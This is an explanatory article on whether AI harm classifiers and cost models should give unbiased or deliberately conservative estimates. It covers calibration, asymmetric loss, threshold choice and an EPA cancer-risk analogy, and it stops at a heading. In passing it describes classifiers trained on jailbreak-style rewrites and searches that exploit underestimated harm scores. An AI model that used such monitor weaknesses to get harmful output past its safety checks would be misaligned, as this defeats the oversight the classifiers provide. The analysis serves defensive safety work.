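# Unbiased or deliberately conservative estimates of what an AI system must not do

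## Learned harm boundaries and what it means to bias them

AI systems that answer questions, write code or control machines need a way to separate permitted acts from forbidden ones. Programmers can write a few of these limits as explicit rules, such as a maximum speed for a robot arm, but most are hard to specify this way. For example, nobody has a formula for whether a paragraph of chemistry will help a student or a poisoner. Developers therefore collect examples that people or other AI systems have marked as harmful or harmless, and fit a model to them. The harm boundary is the fitted model's dividing line between what the system may and may not do.

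Because the examples are finite and imperfect, the learned boundary is always somewhat wrong. A miss is a harmful act that the model classifies as allowed, and a false alarm is a harmless act that it classifies as forbidden. A miss can do much more damage than a false alarm, which usually leaves someone without an answer. Some existing systems account for this imbalance in the estimate of harm itself, and others in the decision that uses the estimate.

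### The models that draw the line

A harm classifier labels a request or response as allowed or forbidden. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one way to build one. The researchers started with a list of principles specifying which classes of content to allow or disallow, so that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. They used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to generate many synthetic requests and responses in each class. They then translated some into other languages and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get around a model's safety training. They trained the classifiers on this material and a fixed set of harmless queries, which they included to reduce false alarms. In use, one classifier screens what the user sends, another screens what the chatbot writes, and the system blocks what they flag.

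A harm classifier normally bases its label on a number. Many harm classifiers are language models that generate a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain how to get a probability from these models by rescaling the raw scores for the two words so that they sum to one. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) instead use a model that computes how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and how probable it would be if it were safe. The harm score is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second, and a score above zero means "unsafe". The logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), converts the score s into a probability, so a score of zero corresponds to 50%. Lek and colleagues fitted the model to 40,000 labelled examples, mainly by penalising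 low probability on the correct label. Harm classifiers are used to block text, and researchers also use them to grade attacks on chatbots and to measure how often chatbots refuse.

A reward model scores how good a response is. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a chatbot writes responses, receives a score for each and shifts toward the kind that score well. The data are comparisons: an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model connects these choices to scores. If r(y) is the score of response y, then

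P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)).

Equal scores imply even odds, and a gap of 2 implies that the higher-scoring response is preferred about 88% of the time. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. The chatbot is then trained to maximise those scores, usually with a penalty for drifting far from its earlier behaviour. Maximising the reward without such a penalty tends to make responses worse, as Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*.

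A cost model scores harm (called "cost" in this literature), and training must keep that score below a limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought the idea to chatbots. Annotators first marked each question and answer as safe or unsafe, where "safe" required no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings trained a cost model by the same Bradley-Terry method, except that the more harmful response counted as the winner.

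Comparisons alone cannot locate the harm boundary, because adding 10 to every score leaves the differences between scores, and therefore the predicted choices, unchanged. Dai and colleagues therefore added a second term to the training loss, which uses the safe and unsafe labels to push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. They interpret this term as a comparison with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the boundary. Chittepu and colleagues leave the term out, objecting that it artificially inflates the scores of harmful responses and deflates those of harmless ones. But they still treat zero as the dividing line, even though the comparisons don't determine where zero lies. An estimate can only be unbiased with respect to some true value, and a score relative to a boundary has no true value until somebody fixes the boundary.

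Even with labels, the learned boundary is imprecise. Annotators in Dai and colleagues' *Safe RLHF* study agreed on safety about 67% of the time. The study's cost model, trained on data from all three rounds, put about 86% of test responses on the correct side of zero.

### The constrained problem

Constrained reinforcement learning puts reward and cost together. In one line, the problem is to

maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ limit,

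where E stands for the expected value, the average over everything the system might do, weighted by how likely it is. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gives the general version, which allows several kinds of cost, each with its own limit, and adds each cost up over the steps that an agent takes. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the same problem for agents in general, with reward measuring performance at the task and cost measuring safety. For chatbots the limit is commonly zero.

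Dai and colleagues first formulated a stricter constraint, which required every response to have a cost at or below zero. They found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average instead. Nine responses at −1 and one at +5 satisfy this weaker constraint because they average −0.4, even though one response in ten is well over the limit. To enforce the average, training subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward, raising the multiple when average cost is too high and lowering it when cost is comfortably under the limit.

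### Bias, variance and calibration

An estimator is a rule for turning data into a guess about an unknown quantity. For a harm score, the rule is the whole procedure of collecting labels and training a model, and the unknown quantity is how harmful a given response really is. If a developer repeats the procedure many times with fresh annotations and scores the same response after each run, the scores will vary. The estimator's bias is the average of these scores minus the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their own average, and the square root of the variance, the standard deviation, measures the spread in the same units as the score. An unbiased estimator has errors that average to zero over repetitions. A conservative estimator is designed to overstate harm, or understate reward, on average.

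Bias here means statistical bias, not prejudice. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes statistical bias as a systematic distortion, unlike random error, which balances out on average. It discusses the legal sense of bias, unlawful discrimination, separately.

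Statisticians are fairly willing to use biased estimators. An estimator's mean squared error equals its variance plus the square of its bias, so a little bias can reduce the error if it lowers the variance enough. For example, when estimating the variance of a normally distributed quantity from n measurements, dividing the sum of squared deviations by n − 1 gives an unbiased estimate, but dividing by n + 1 gives a smaller mean squared error. There is a separate reason for bias in safety work, where an error in one direction counts for more than an equal error in the other (an asymmetric loss).

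An unbiased estimate can also become biased when it is converted to another scale. Suppose that the true harm score of a response is −1 and that training produces an estimate of −2 half the time and 0 the other half. The estimated score is unbiased because it averages −1. But the logistic function converts the two estimates to probabilities of 12% and 50%, which average 31%, while the true score converts to 27%. A developer who wants an unbiased estimate of harm therefore has to choose whether the score or the probability should be unbiased.

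Calibration is the more common standard for probabilities. A classifier is calibrated when, for example, about 80% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 80% turn out as predicted. Calibration is an average over many different cases, whereas bias concerns repeated estimates of a single case. A well-calibrated model can still be useless. If 2% of requests are harmful, a classifier that gives every request a 2% chance of harm is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

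The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. Liu and colleagues measured it for nine harm classifiers on 12 datasets and found most of them overconfident. The lowest average error was 14.4% on requests and 11.4% on responses. Some newer models do better. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an error of 4.3% for one classifier, which a simple rescaling cut to 1.5%. Such results may not hold in other settings. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, tested public classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of input, including records of an AI agent's use of tools, and every one had an error above 30 percentage points on at least one of them. The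 measure also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A classifier that is 90% confident and right 80% of the time gets the same score as one that is 80% confident and right 90% of the time, although only the first is likely to let harmful material through with too little doubt.

### Where caution can enter

A developer who worries more about misses than about false alarms can act at three points. The earliest is the loss, the formula that training minimises. Pham and colleagues add a term that penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, reasoning that a system can pass a doubtful case to a human reviewer but will act on a confident mistake. The term lowers unwarranted confidence in both "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, so it makes the classifier readier to defer without biasing it toward calling things harmful. A different asymmetric loss could create that bias.

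The next place to bias a harm boundary is the threshold or constraint that a developer applies to the finished model's output. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) do this in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes a later version of Anthropic's system. They set the more accurate of two classifiers to flag 0.1% of a public set of chatbot conversations. The other classifier, which uses less compute and screens everything first, flags much more readily and passes about a tenth of traffic on for a second check. It can be this strict because it only escalates what it flags and refuses nothing itself. Moving a threshold only works if the scores are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* found that a classifier which reasons in words before its verdict put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so moving its threshold would change almost nothing.

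Constraints can be made cautious in the same way. Dai and colleagues include an adjustable offset that can force the average cost below zero by some margin. Chittepu and colleagues fit their cost model with the plain Bradley-Terry loss and put the caution in the constraint. They require the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation of cost across responses to stay under the limit, then test the trained chatbot on held-out prompts.

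The last point is the search, the procedure that uses the scores to choose what the system does. Searches differ in how strongly they optimise the scores. RLHF restrains its search by penalising drift from earlier behaviour, without changing the reward or cost models. A search can also run long after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) presents a method that leaves the chatbot's weights frozen and trades reward against cost while the chatbot generates its response. The same cost model may therefore be used with a weak search in one product and a strong one in another, and a search that tries many options is more likely to find one whose harm the model has underestimated.

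### Two responses with the same score

Suppose a chatbot has drafted two responses, A and B, and its cost model gives each an estimated harm score of −0.5, where scores above zero count as harmful. Response A resembles many annotated examples, and the error in its score has a standard deviation of 0.2. Response B is an unusual case, and the standard deviation is 1.0. If the errors are unbiased and normally distributed, A is harmful only if its score is too low by more than 2.5 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.6%. For B, an error of more than half a standard deviation is enough, and the probability is about 31%.

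Any rule that uses only the unbiased point estimate treats A and B the same. Both pass a threshold at zero, and in the constrained problem each contributes −0.5 to the average cost. A flat safety margin does not separate them either, since adding 0.3 to every score allows both and adding 0.6 blocks both. To allow A and block B, the system has to take the standard deviation into account. The question is whether to bias the harm estimate itself toward caution or to keep it unbiased and apply the caution when the system decides.

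One answer is to build the caution into the estimate. A cost model might output its best guess plus one standard deviation, which gives −0.3 for A and +0.5 for B. B is then over the line for every component that uses the number, even those that can't handle uncertainty. The other answer is to keep the estimate at −0.5, report the standard deviation beside it, and let the decision rule set the acceptable risk. A rule that forbids anything with more than a 5% chance of harm also stops B and allows A, and a developer who tolerates more or fewer misses can change the 5% without retraining the model.

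## Asymmetric loss and the bias it justifies

Developers who want a cautious harm estimate need a way to decide how cautious to make it. The usual statistical method starts with a loss function, which measures how bad each possible error is. The best estimate is the one with the lowest average loss, and when the loss is asymmetric, that estimate is usually biased. The theory gives both the size and direction of the bias.

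### From the loss to the estimate

Suppose that, given the evidence, a response's true harm score is equally likely to be −2, −1.5, −1, 0 or +3. A cost model has to output a single number.

Under squared error, the loss is (x − Y)², where x is the estimate and Y is the true score. As x rises, the average loss changes at the rate 2(x − E[Y]), so it is lowest where x equals the mean, −0.3. Under absolute error, the loss is |x − Y|. A small increase in x raises the loss for every value of Y below x and lowers it by the same amount for every value above. The average loss is therefore lowest where Y is equally likely to fall on either side of x, which is the median, −1.

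Now let the two directions count differently. Each unit of understated harm carries a penalty of a, and each unit of overstated harm a penalty of b. Economists call this linlin loss, because it is linear on both sides. Raising x slightly saves a when the true score is above x and adds b when it is below. If F(x) is the probability that the true score is at or below x, the two effects balance when

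a(1 − F(x)) = b·F(x), or F(x) = a/(a + b).

The best estimate is the quantile that the true score is at or below with probability a/(a + b). Equal penalties give the median again. If understating harm is nine times as bad as overstating it, the best estimate is the 90% quantile, which is +3 in this example. The same evidence has produced estimates of −1, −0.3 and +3, and the response is forbidden only under the last.

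Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows what can go wrong when nobody specifies the loss in advance. He simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared several forecasters. The "statistician" knew how the prices arose and forecast their true mean each day, while the "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day. The statistician had the lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), because most prices fell well below the mean. A forecaster who forecast the median, knowing that absolute error would be the measure, scored 0.86. Similarly, if developers choose between cost models by squared error, a model that overstates harm by exactly the right amount for their real penalties will look worse than an unbiased one.

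### Linex loss

Linlin loss treats the tenth unit of understated harm just like the first. A developer may think that large misses are disproportionately bad, and a loss called linex (short for "linear-exponential") expresses this. The economist Hal Varian introduced it in the 1970s for property tax assessment. Let e be the true score minus the estimate, so that a positive e means understated harm. Leaving out a scale factor, the loss is

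L(e) = exp(ae) − ae − 1.

Here a sets the degree of asymmetry. When a is positive, the loss grows roughly exponentially as an estimate understates harm and roughly linearly as it overstates harm. With a = 2, understating harm by 0.2 is only 1.3 times as bad as overstating it by 0.2. The ratio is 3.9 for errors of 1 and 16 for errors of 2.

The best estimate under linex takes a few lines to derive. Substituting Y − x for e, the average loss is

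exp(−ax)·E[exp(aY)] − a(E[Y] − x) − 1.

Setting its derivative with respect to x to zero gives exp(ax) = E[exp(aY)], so

x = (1/a)·log E[exp(aY)].

If Y is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(aY)] = exp(aμ + a²σ²/2), and the answer simplifies to

x = μ + (a/2)σ².

If Y is normally distributed, the best estimate under linex loss is the mean plus a bias proportional to the variance. As a shrinks toward zero, linex approaches squared error and the bias disappears. If large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, as in Student's t distribution, E[exp(aY)] is infinite and every finite estimate has infinite average loss. The quantile used under linlin loss still exists, which is a practical argument for linlin.

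### Why the sample mean is inadmissible

In 1986 the statistician Arnold Zellner showed that the sample mean, the standard unbiased estimator of the mean of a normal distribution, is inadmissible under linex loss. This means that some other estimator does at least as well whatever the true value is, and better for at least one true value, so nobody who accepts the loss has a reason to use the sample mean.

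*On the Admissibility of an Estimator of a Normal Mean Vector* (Parsian, 1990) gives the result for n measurements with a known variance σ². Zellner treated overestimates as the worse error, so he subtracted a correction from the sample mean. For harm, underestimates are the worse error, so the better estimator adds the correction, giving the sample mean plus aσ²/(2n).

Suppose n annotators score the same response, and the average of their scores has variance s² = σ²/n. Under linex loss, the plain average has an expected loss of exp(a²s²/2) − 1, whatever the true score is. The corrected average has an expected loss of a²s²/2. Because exp(z) − 1 is greater than z for every positive z, the correction always lowers the expected loss. With a = 2 and s = 1, the expected loss falls from 6.39 to 2.

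Parsian also reports a later proof, by Rojo, that the corrected estimator is admissible. But admissibility is a weak requirement. Rojo's theorem also covers an estimator that multiplies the sample mean by 0.01 and adds 5, which almost ignores the data. It is admissible because it does very well if the true value is near 5. The useful part of the result is that an unbiased estimate can be improved on under linex loss.

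Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, applies the same reasoning to regression, which predicts a new case from its features. The least squares prediction is unbiased and again inadmissible under linex loss. The correction is *a*/2 times the prediction's variance, which grows as the new case's features move away from those in the training data, so unusual cases get larger corrections. Zellner was mainly arguing against economists who treated biased forecasts as evidence that forecasters were irrational. A forecaster with an asymmetric loss should be biased, so a cost model that overstates harm on average isn't necessarily faulty.

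### The two responses again

Responses A and B both have an unbiased harm estimate of −0.5, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.0. If each true score is normally distributed around its estimate, the correction under linex loss with a = 2 is (a/2)σ², which equals the variance, or 0.04 for A and 1.0 for B. This raises the estimates to −0.46 and +0.5, so the system allows A and forbids B.

Linlin loss leads to the same decisions. If understating harm is nine times as bad as overstating it, the best estimate is the 90% quantile, which for a normal distribution lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. This gives about −0.24 for A and +0.78 for B. But because B's standard deviation is five times A's, its shift above the mean is five times as large as A's under linlin loss and 25 times as large under linex loss.

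### The case against a constant shift

Adding the same amount to every harm score would be simpler. Granger (2001) proposed adding a constant bias to forecasts as a useful "although suboptimal" way of handling general losses in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, first published in 1969. A constant is exactly right if every forecast is equally uncertain and the errors are normal.

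Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, compared three forecasts under linex loss when the uncertainty varies, as it does between calm and turbulent periods in financial markets. The forecasts were the plain mean, the mean plus a constant based on the average variance, and the mean plus a correction based on the current variance. The third is always best. The constant is too large in calm periods, and it beats the plain mean only when the variance is above some level.

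We can apply Christoffersen and Diebold's formulas to A and B. If the two kinds of response reach the system equally often, the average variance is 0.52, and with a = 2 the constant shift is also 0.52.

| Rule | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Expected loss for A | Expected loss for B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.08 | 6.39 | 3.24 |
| Constant shift of 0.52 | +0.02 | +0.02 | 0.42 | 2.65 | 1.54 |
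| Shift equal to each response's variance | −0.46 | +0.50 | 0.08 | 2.00 | 1.04 |

The constant shift forbids both responses. It reduces the average loss because B's errors are so large, but it makes the loss on A about five times as high as it would be with no shift. No shift is better for any response with a standard deviation below about 0.49. Tuning the constant helps only a little. The best single shift for this mixture, 0.72, still leaves an average loss of 1.44 and forbids both responses by a wider margin.

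A constant margin can also be too small. If 99% of responses resemble A and 1% resemble B, the average variance is only about 0.05. A constant shift of that size leaves both scores at −0.45, so B still passes. A developer who tunes a constant margin on ordinary traffic may therefore get almost no protection in the rare, uncertain cases that need it most.

Christoffersen and Diebold show that when errors are not normally distributed, the right bias can depend on features of the distribution other than its variance, such as how lopsided it is. A response that is probably harmless but has a small chance of being extremely harmful needs a larger linex correction than one calculated from its variance alone. Linlin loss is easier to handle here, since the developer can read the quantile directly off whatever distribution the model supplies.

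### The yes-or-no version

For a harm classifier, the only question is whether to allow or forbid. Let m be the penalty for a miss and f the penalty for a false alarm, and let correct decisions carry no penalty. If the probability of harm is p, allowing the response has an expected penalty of pm, and forbidding it has an expected penalty of (1 − p)f. Forbidding is better when

p > f/(f + m).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a more general form of this rule, in which correct decisions can have consequences too. So it can be rational to act as if something is true even when it probably isn't. In one of his examples, a bank declines a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

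If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. The rule therefore allows response A, which has a 0.6% chance of being harmful, and forbids response B, which has a 31% chance. This matches the linlin result because the 90% quantile of a harm score is above zero exactly when the chance of a score above zero is more than 10%. Here, comparing a conservative estimate with zero gives the same decisions as comparing an unbiased probability with the 10% threshold.

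The penalties may also differ from case to case. In Elkan's fraud example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it, and declining a payment gains $20 if it was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was legitimate. The bank should therefore decline a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. The same reasoning supports using different thresholds in a harm classifier that covers both insults and weapons. In a newsletter post, *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001), Elkan described work with Bianca Zadrozny on the harder problem where the penalties for new cases are unknown, so the system has to estimate them as well as the probabilities.

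### Reweighting the data or moving the threshold

A developer can make a classifier follow the 10% rule by either training it on the data as they are and lowering its threshold from 50% to 10%, or keeping the threshold at 50% and making harmful examples count for more than harmless ones in training. Elkan proved that, for a desired threshold p*, the second method requires multiplying the number or weight of harmless examples by p*/(1 − p*), which is one ninth here.

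In the ideal case, the two methods make identical decisions. *StateComp* (2026), a paper on when AI agents should compress their records of past steps, derives the same equivalence for a different decision with unequal penalties. Reweighting multiplies the odds of harm by nine, so a 10% chance becomes 50%, B's 31% becomes 80%, and A's 0.6% becomes about 5%. The reweighted classifier is a conservative estimator, and its outputs are no longer calibrated probabilities.

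Reweighting adds log 9, or about 2.2, to every score on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)). This constant shift separates A from B because their log-odds of harm, −5.1 for A and −0.8 for B, already reflect the uncertainty. A cost model's best guess of −0.5 does not reflect it, and adding a constant to that guess cannot correct the omission.

Elkan recommended training on the data as given and then moving the threshold. He argued that changing the balance of the training data has little effect on what the model learns for the Bayesian classifiers and decision trees common at the time.

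Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, found that moving the threshold is optimal when the model is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities and there are plenty of data. A less flexible model has to make errors somewhere, and the penalties should influence where. They illustrate this with a classifier that can only draw a straight line between two overlapping groups of points. As the penalty ratio changes, the best line rotates, and the best lines at the two extremes are at right angles to each other. Moving the threshold can't reproduce this because it shifts the line without rotating it.

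They also compared the methods on a German bank's records of 1,000 loan applicants. Moving the threshold earned an average of 3.0 Deutsche Marks per applicant, and reweighting earned 19.8. These averages are very noisy, with standard errors of 18.1 and 14.7, but a test that compared the methods applicant by applicant found a significant difference. On two smaller medical datasets, reweighting brought no substantial gain. Reweighting may also cause the model to memorise the quirks of a few training examples if they carry most of the weight.

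For harm classifiers, this suggests moving the threshold when the classifier is a large language model, because it can represent very complicated boundaries. Reweighting makes more sense for a small, low-compute classifier that screens every message, if the developer has enough harmful examples.

Moving the threshold requires trustworthy probabilities. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated and the system allows only items the classifier scores as less than 10% likely to be harmful, at most 10% of what it allows will be harmful. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested this kind of guarantee on six datasets for moderation, safety and document filtering. Simple ways of choosing the threshold, including setting it equal to the target error rate, exceeded that rate in roughly half of the settings. One model's average calibration error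 was 3.4% on one dataset and 29% on another.

Probabilities can also be too high because harmful requests are rarer in use than in the training data. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which studies filters for poisoned documents in the material that chatbots retrieve, identifies the assumption that these rates match as the one that fails in its setting. Elkan's correction assumes that only the share of harmful cases has changed. Suppose half of the training examples were harmful but only 1% of real requests are. A score of 90% then corresponds to a true probability of about 8%, which is under the 10% threshold. A developer who leaves the scores uncorrected and keeps the default threshold of 50% is unintentionally treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

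### Where the penalty ratio comes from

Developers often don't choose how much worse to treat a miss than a false alarm. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of harm classifiers in Southeast Asian languages and cultures, notes that classifiers commonly use a threshold of 50%, which treats the two errors as equally bad if the probabilities are calibrated. Two of the three models it examined had their best F1 at a threshold near 10%. F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct, but it doesn't account for how bad each kind of error is. The low thresholds may therefore reflect scores that run too low on these texts more than the harm of a miss.

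*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two other rules, both of which imply a ratio. The first picks the threshold that maximises the share of harmful cases caught plus the share of harmless cases allowed. This gives the two error rates equal weight, however rare harmful cases are. If 2% of real requests are harmful, the rule in effect treats a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm. The second rule, which the paper calls pessimistic, sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that the classifier misses none of them. No finite ratio justifies this in general. Because the threshold depends on a single example, one harmless item mislabelled as harmful could lower it a lot.

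Another approach is to ask someone who bears the consequences. In *Real Estate Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, Cain and Janssen (1995) asked a real estate agent about the losses from overvaluing or undervaluing a house in imagined cases. With straight lines fitted to the answers, overvaluing was about 1.5 times as bad as undervaluing. The shape of the loss also mattered. At their price model's typical error of about $8,500, the fitted linlin loss lowers a valuation by roughly $2,100, while the linex loss fitted to the same answers lowers it by less than $800. Getting this far took "extensive discussions", even though the losses were mostly financial. For a chatbot, a miss may hurt strangers while a false alarm annoys customers, and there is no obvious person to ask. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* treats the ratio as a "governance input" for the organisation to set, and tries values of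 1, 5, 10 and 20.

We can infer a ratio from past behaviour. Zellner shows how to estimate the linex parameter, a, from a forecaster's average error. For predictions of harm, a is twice the average overstatement divided by the variance of the prediction. A cost model that overstates harm by 0.3 on average, with a variance of 0.5, behaves as if a were 1.2. Zellner cautions that we can't tell from the errors alone whether the bias was deliberate, a mistake or a peculiarity of the period.

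Tsionas's *Linex and double-linex regression for parameter estimation and forecasting* instead estimates the parameter from how lopsided the errors in a dataset are, and gets a value of about 3.5 for data on management practices and company sales. This is a reasonable way to describe errors, but a developer can't use it to judge how bad a miss is. Two chatbots could have identical patterns of error, but a miss could do more harm if the chatbot works in a virology laboratory than if it gives cooking advice.

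### How much the ratio matters

B becomes forbidden once a miss is about 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm, and A only once it is about 160 times as bad, so any ratio between these gives the same two decisions. With linex loss, the same holds for any a between 1 and 25. The quantile also moves slowly as the ratio grows. In Cain and Janssen's table, raising the ratio from 10 to 100 increases the right shift only from 1.34 to 2.33 standard deviations. This again relies on normal errors, and heavier tails would make the shift grow faster.

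Mistakes near the threshold also add little to the expected penalty. *StateComp* shows that the extra expected penalty from a wrong decision is the sum of the two penalties times the distance between the probability and the right threshold. With penalties of 9 and 1, allowing a response that has an 11% chance of being harmful adds only 0.1 to the expected penalty, while allowing B adds 2.1. A slightly wrong ratio of penalties changes only decisions that were already close.

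The ratio matters much more when many cases are ambiguous. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text, as a filter on requests to a chatbot. On AdvBench, a set of blatantly harmful requests, Jev's average probability of harm was 0.98, and few requests got through across a wide range of thresholds. On the harmful half of XSTest, whose requests are harder to classify, the average was 0.87, and the share that got through rose substantially with the threshold. A developer who tested only on AdvBench could easily conclude that the threshold hardly matters.

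The best choice of classifier can also depend on the ratio. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared language models as content moderators on seven benchmarks with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 7.5% of the harmful items and flagged 27.2% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini missed 24.9% and flagged 5.7%. On this balanced mixture, Gemma has the lower expected penalty if a miss is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 2% of items were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be more than about 61 times as bad for Gemma to be the better choice.

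## Caution in the estimate or caution in the decision

A developer who knows how much worse a miss is than a false alarm must decide whether to use that knowledge in the harm estimate or in the decision rule. The usual argument for the decision rule is that estimating harm and choosing how much risk to accept are separate jobs, and that a number that mixes them is hard for others to use. This separation argument depends on four premises, and most disagreements about conservative estimates are about whether they hold.

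### The separation argument

One premise is that the decision-maker, whether a person or software, receives the full probability distribution for a response and not just a point estimate. For response B, that is a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1.0.

That uncertainty also has to be calibrated. Noisy labels and unfamiliar inputs can both break this premise.

The system needs the error penalties when it decides, but the developer doesn't need them when training the model. For example, a company might license one harm classifier to a homework site for children and to a firm that tests computer security. These customers should accept different risks, so a margin trained into the classifier would be wrong for at least one of them. If the developer knew the penalties in advance and they never changed, building them in would do no damage, but it wouldn't improve any decisions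 either.

Finally, errors in the estimate must not influence which cases the system acts on. A search that tries many responses and keeps the one with the lowest harm score breaks this premise, because it favours responses whose harm the model has underestimated.

If all four premises hold, biasing the estimate has no benefit. A conservative score is calculated from the distribution of possible harm, so a decision-maker who has the distribution can calculate the same score or use the distribution in some other way. Therefore, no rule based on the conservative score alone can have a lower expected penalty than the best rule based on the distribution.

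For yes-or-no decisions, the two approaches can match exactly. The match between the 90% quantile and the 10% threshold extends to every penalty ratio. With A's 0.6% chance of being harmful and B's 31%, three different ratios give these decisions:

| How bad a miss is, relative to a false alarm | Quantile to compare with zero | Quantile for A | Quantile for B | Equivalent probability threshold | Decision |
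|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | −0.50 | −0.50 | 50% | Allow both |
| 9 times as bad | 90% | −0.24 | +0.78 | 10% | Allow A, forbid B |
| 199 times as bad | 99.5% | +0.02 | +2.08 | 0.5% | Forbid both |

The difference appears when someone uses the score for another purpose. Suppose a response C has an estimated score of +0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Its 90% quantile is +0.78, the same as B's, although C is almost certainly harmful and B is probably harmless. A customer who considers misses and false alarms equally bad should allow B and forbid C, but can't tell them apart from the quantile. An unbiased point estimate has a similar flaw, since it is −0.5 for both A and B. The separation argument therefore supports reporting the distribution, or at least the probability of harm, rather than an unbiased point estimate alone.

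A conservative score causes more trouble if the next user mistakes it for a best guess. Suppose a cost model outputs the 90% quantile, and the team running the chatbot doesn't know this and adds its own margin of 1.28 standard deviations. The score for A rises from −0.5 to about +0.01, so the system forbids A. Each team meant to treat a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, but together they treat it as about 190 times as bad.

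### Upper bounds on cancer risk

Regulators of toxic chemicals have faced the same choice for decades. US agencies distinguish between risk assessment, in which scientists estimate how dangerous a substance is, and risk management, in which officials decide what to do about it. Nichols and Zeckhauser objected in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986) that the scientists were making part of the officials' decision for them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated a "plausible upper bound" on cancer risk instead of a best estimate, and its senior officials usually saw only the bound.

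To calculate it, EPA scientists combined estimates of how much of a substance escapes into the environment, how much of it reaches people, and how likely each unit of exposure is to cause cancer. They leaned toward caution throughout. They often assumed that factories ran at full capacity and that the most exposed person spent a whole lifetime outdoors at the most polluted spot. The risks were usually too small to observe directly, so the scientists extrapolated from animals given very large doses. They used results from the most sensitive strain and counted benign tumours as well as malignant ones. They also converted doses from animals to people by surface area, which for mice gave estimates about 13 times as high as converting by weight.

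These margins multiply. In an example from Nichols and Zeckhauser, a risk is the product of five independent factors. If assessors set each factor at twice its expected value, which may look reasonable for any one of them, the result is 2⁵ = 32 times the expected risk. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, a group of analysts considered two values for each of three factors and got estimates that differed 35,000-fold. The EPA's standard procedure would have used the most cautious value at every step.

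Finkel (1989), a fellow at the research organisation Resources for the Future, agreed that multiplying five cautious estimates gives a product that is very unlikely to be too low, but he thought critics were confusing the probability of an error with its size. Many of the uncertain quantities are skewed, with a few possible values far above the rest. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about 20% of homes exceeded it. An estimate can therefore be too high for four homes out of five and still be the right one for predicting total harm.

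An invented example shows both effects. A risk is the product of five independent factors, each with a lognormal distribution (its logarithm is normally distributed), and the standard deviation of each logarithm is 1. Multiplying the five medians understates the average risk by a factor of about 12. Multiplying the five 95% upper bounds overstates it by a factor of about 300, and the result has roughly a 1 in 8,500 chance of being too low. The true 95% upper bound on the product is only about three times the average risk. To get a bound with a known confidence level, assessors have to combine the distributions before taking the bound.

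Finkel's point about skewed quantities is a stronger objection to using medians or "most likely" values than to using the mean, as Nichols and Zeckhauser proposed. In one of their examples, scientists give a 90% probability to a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 10% probability to a risk of 1 in 10,000. The mean is about 2 in 100,000, almost twice the most likely value but only a fifth of the upper bound.

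### Comparing one risk with another

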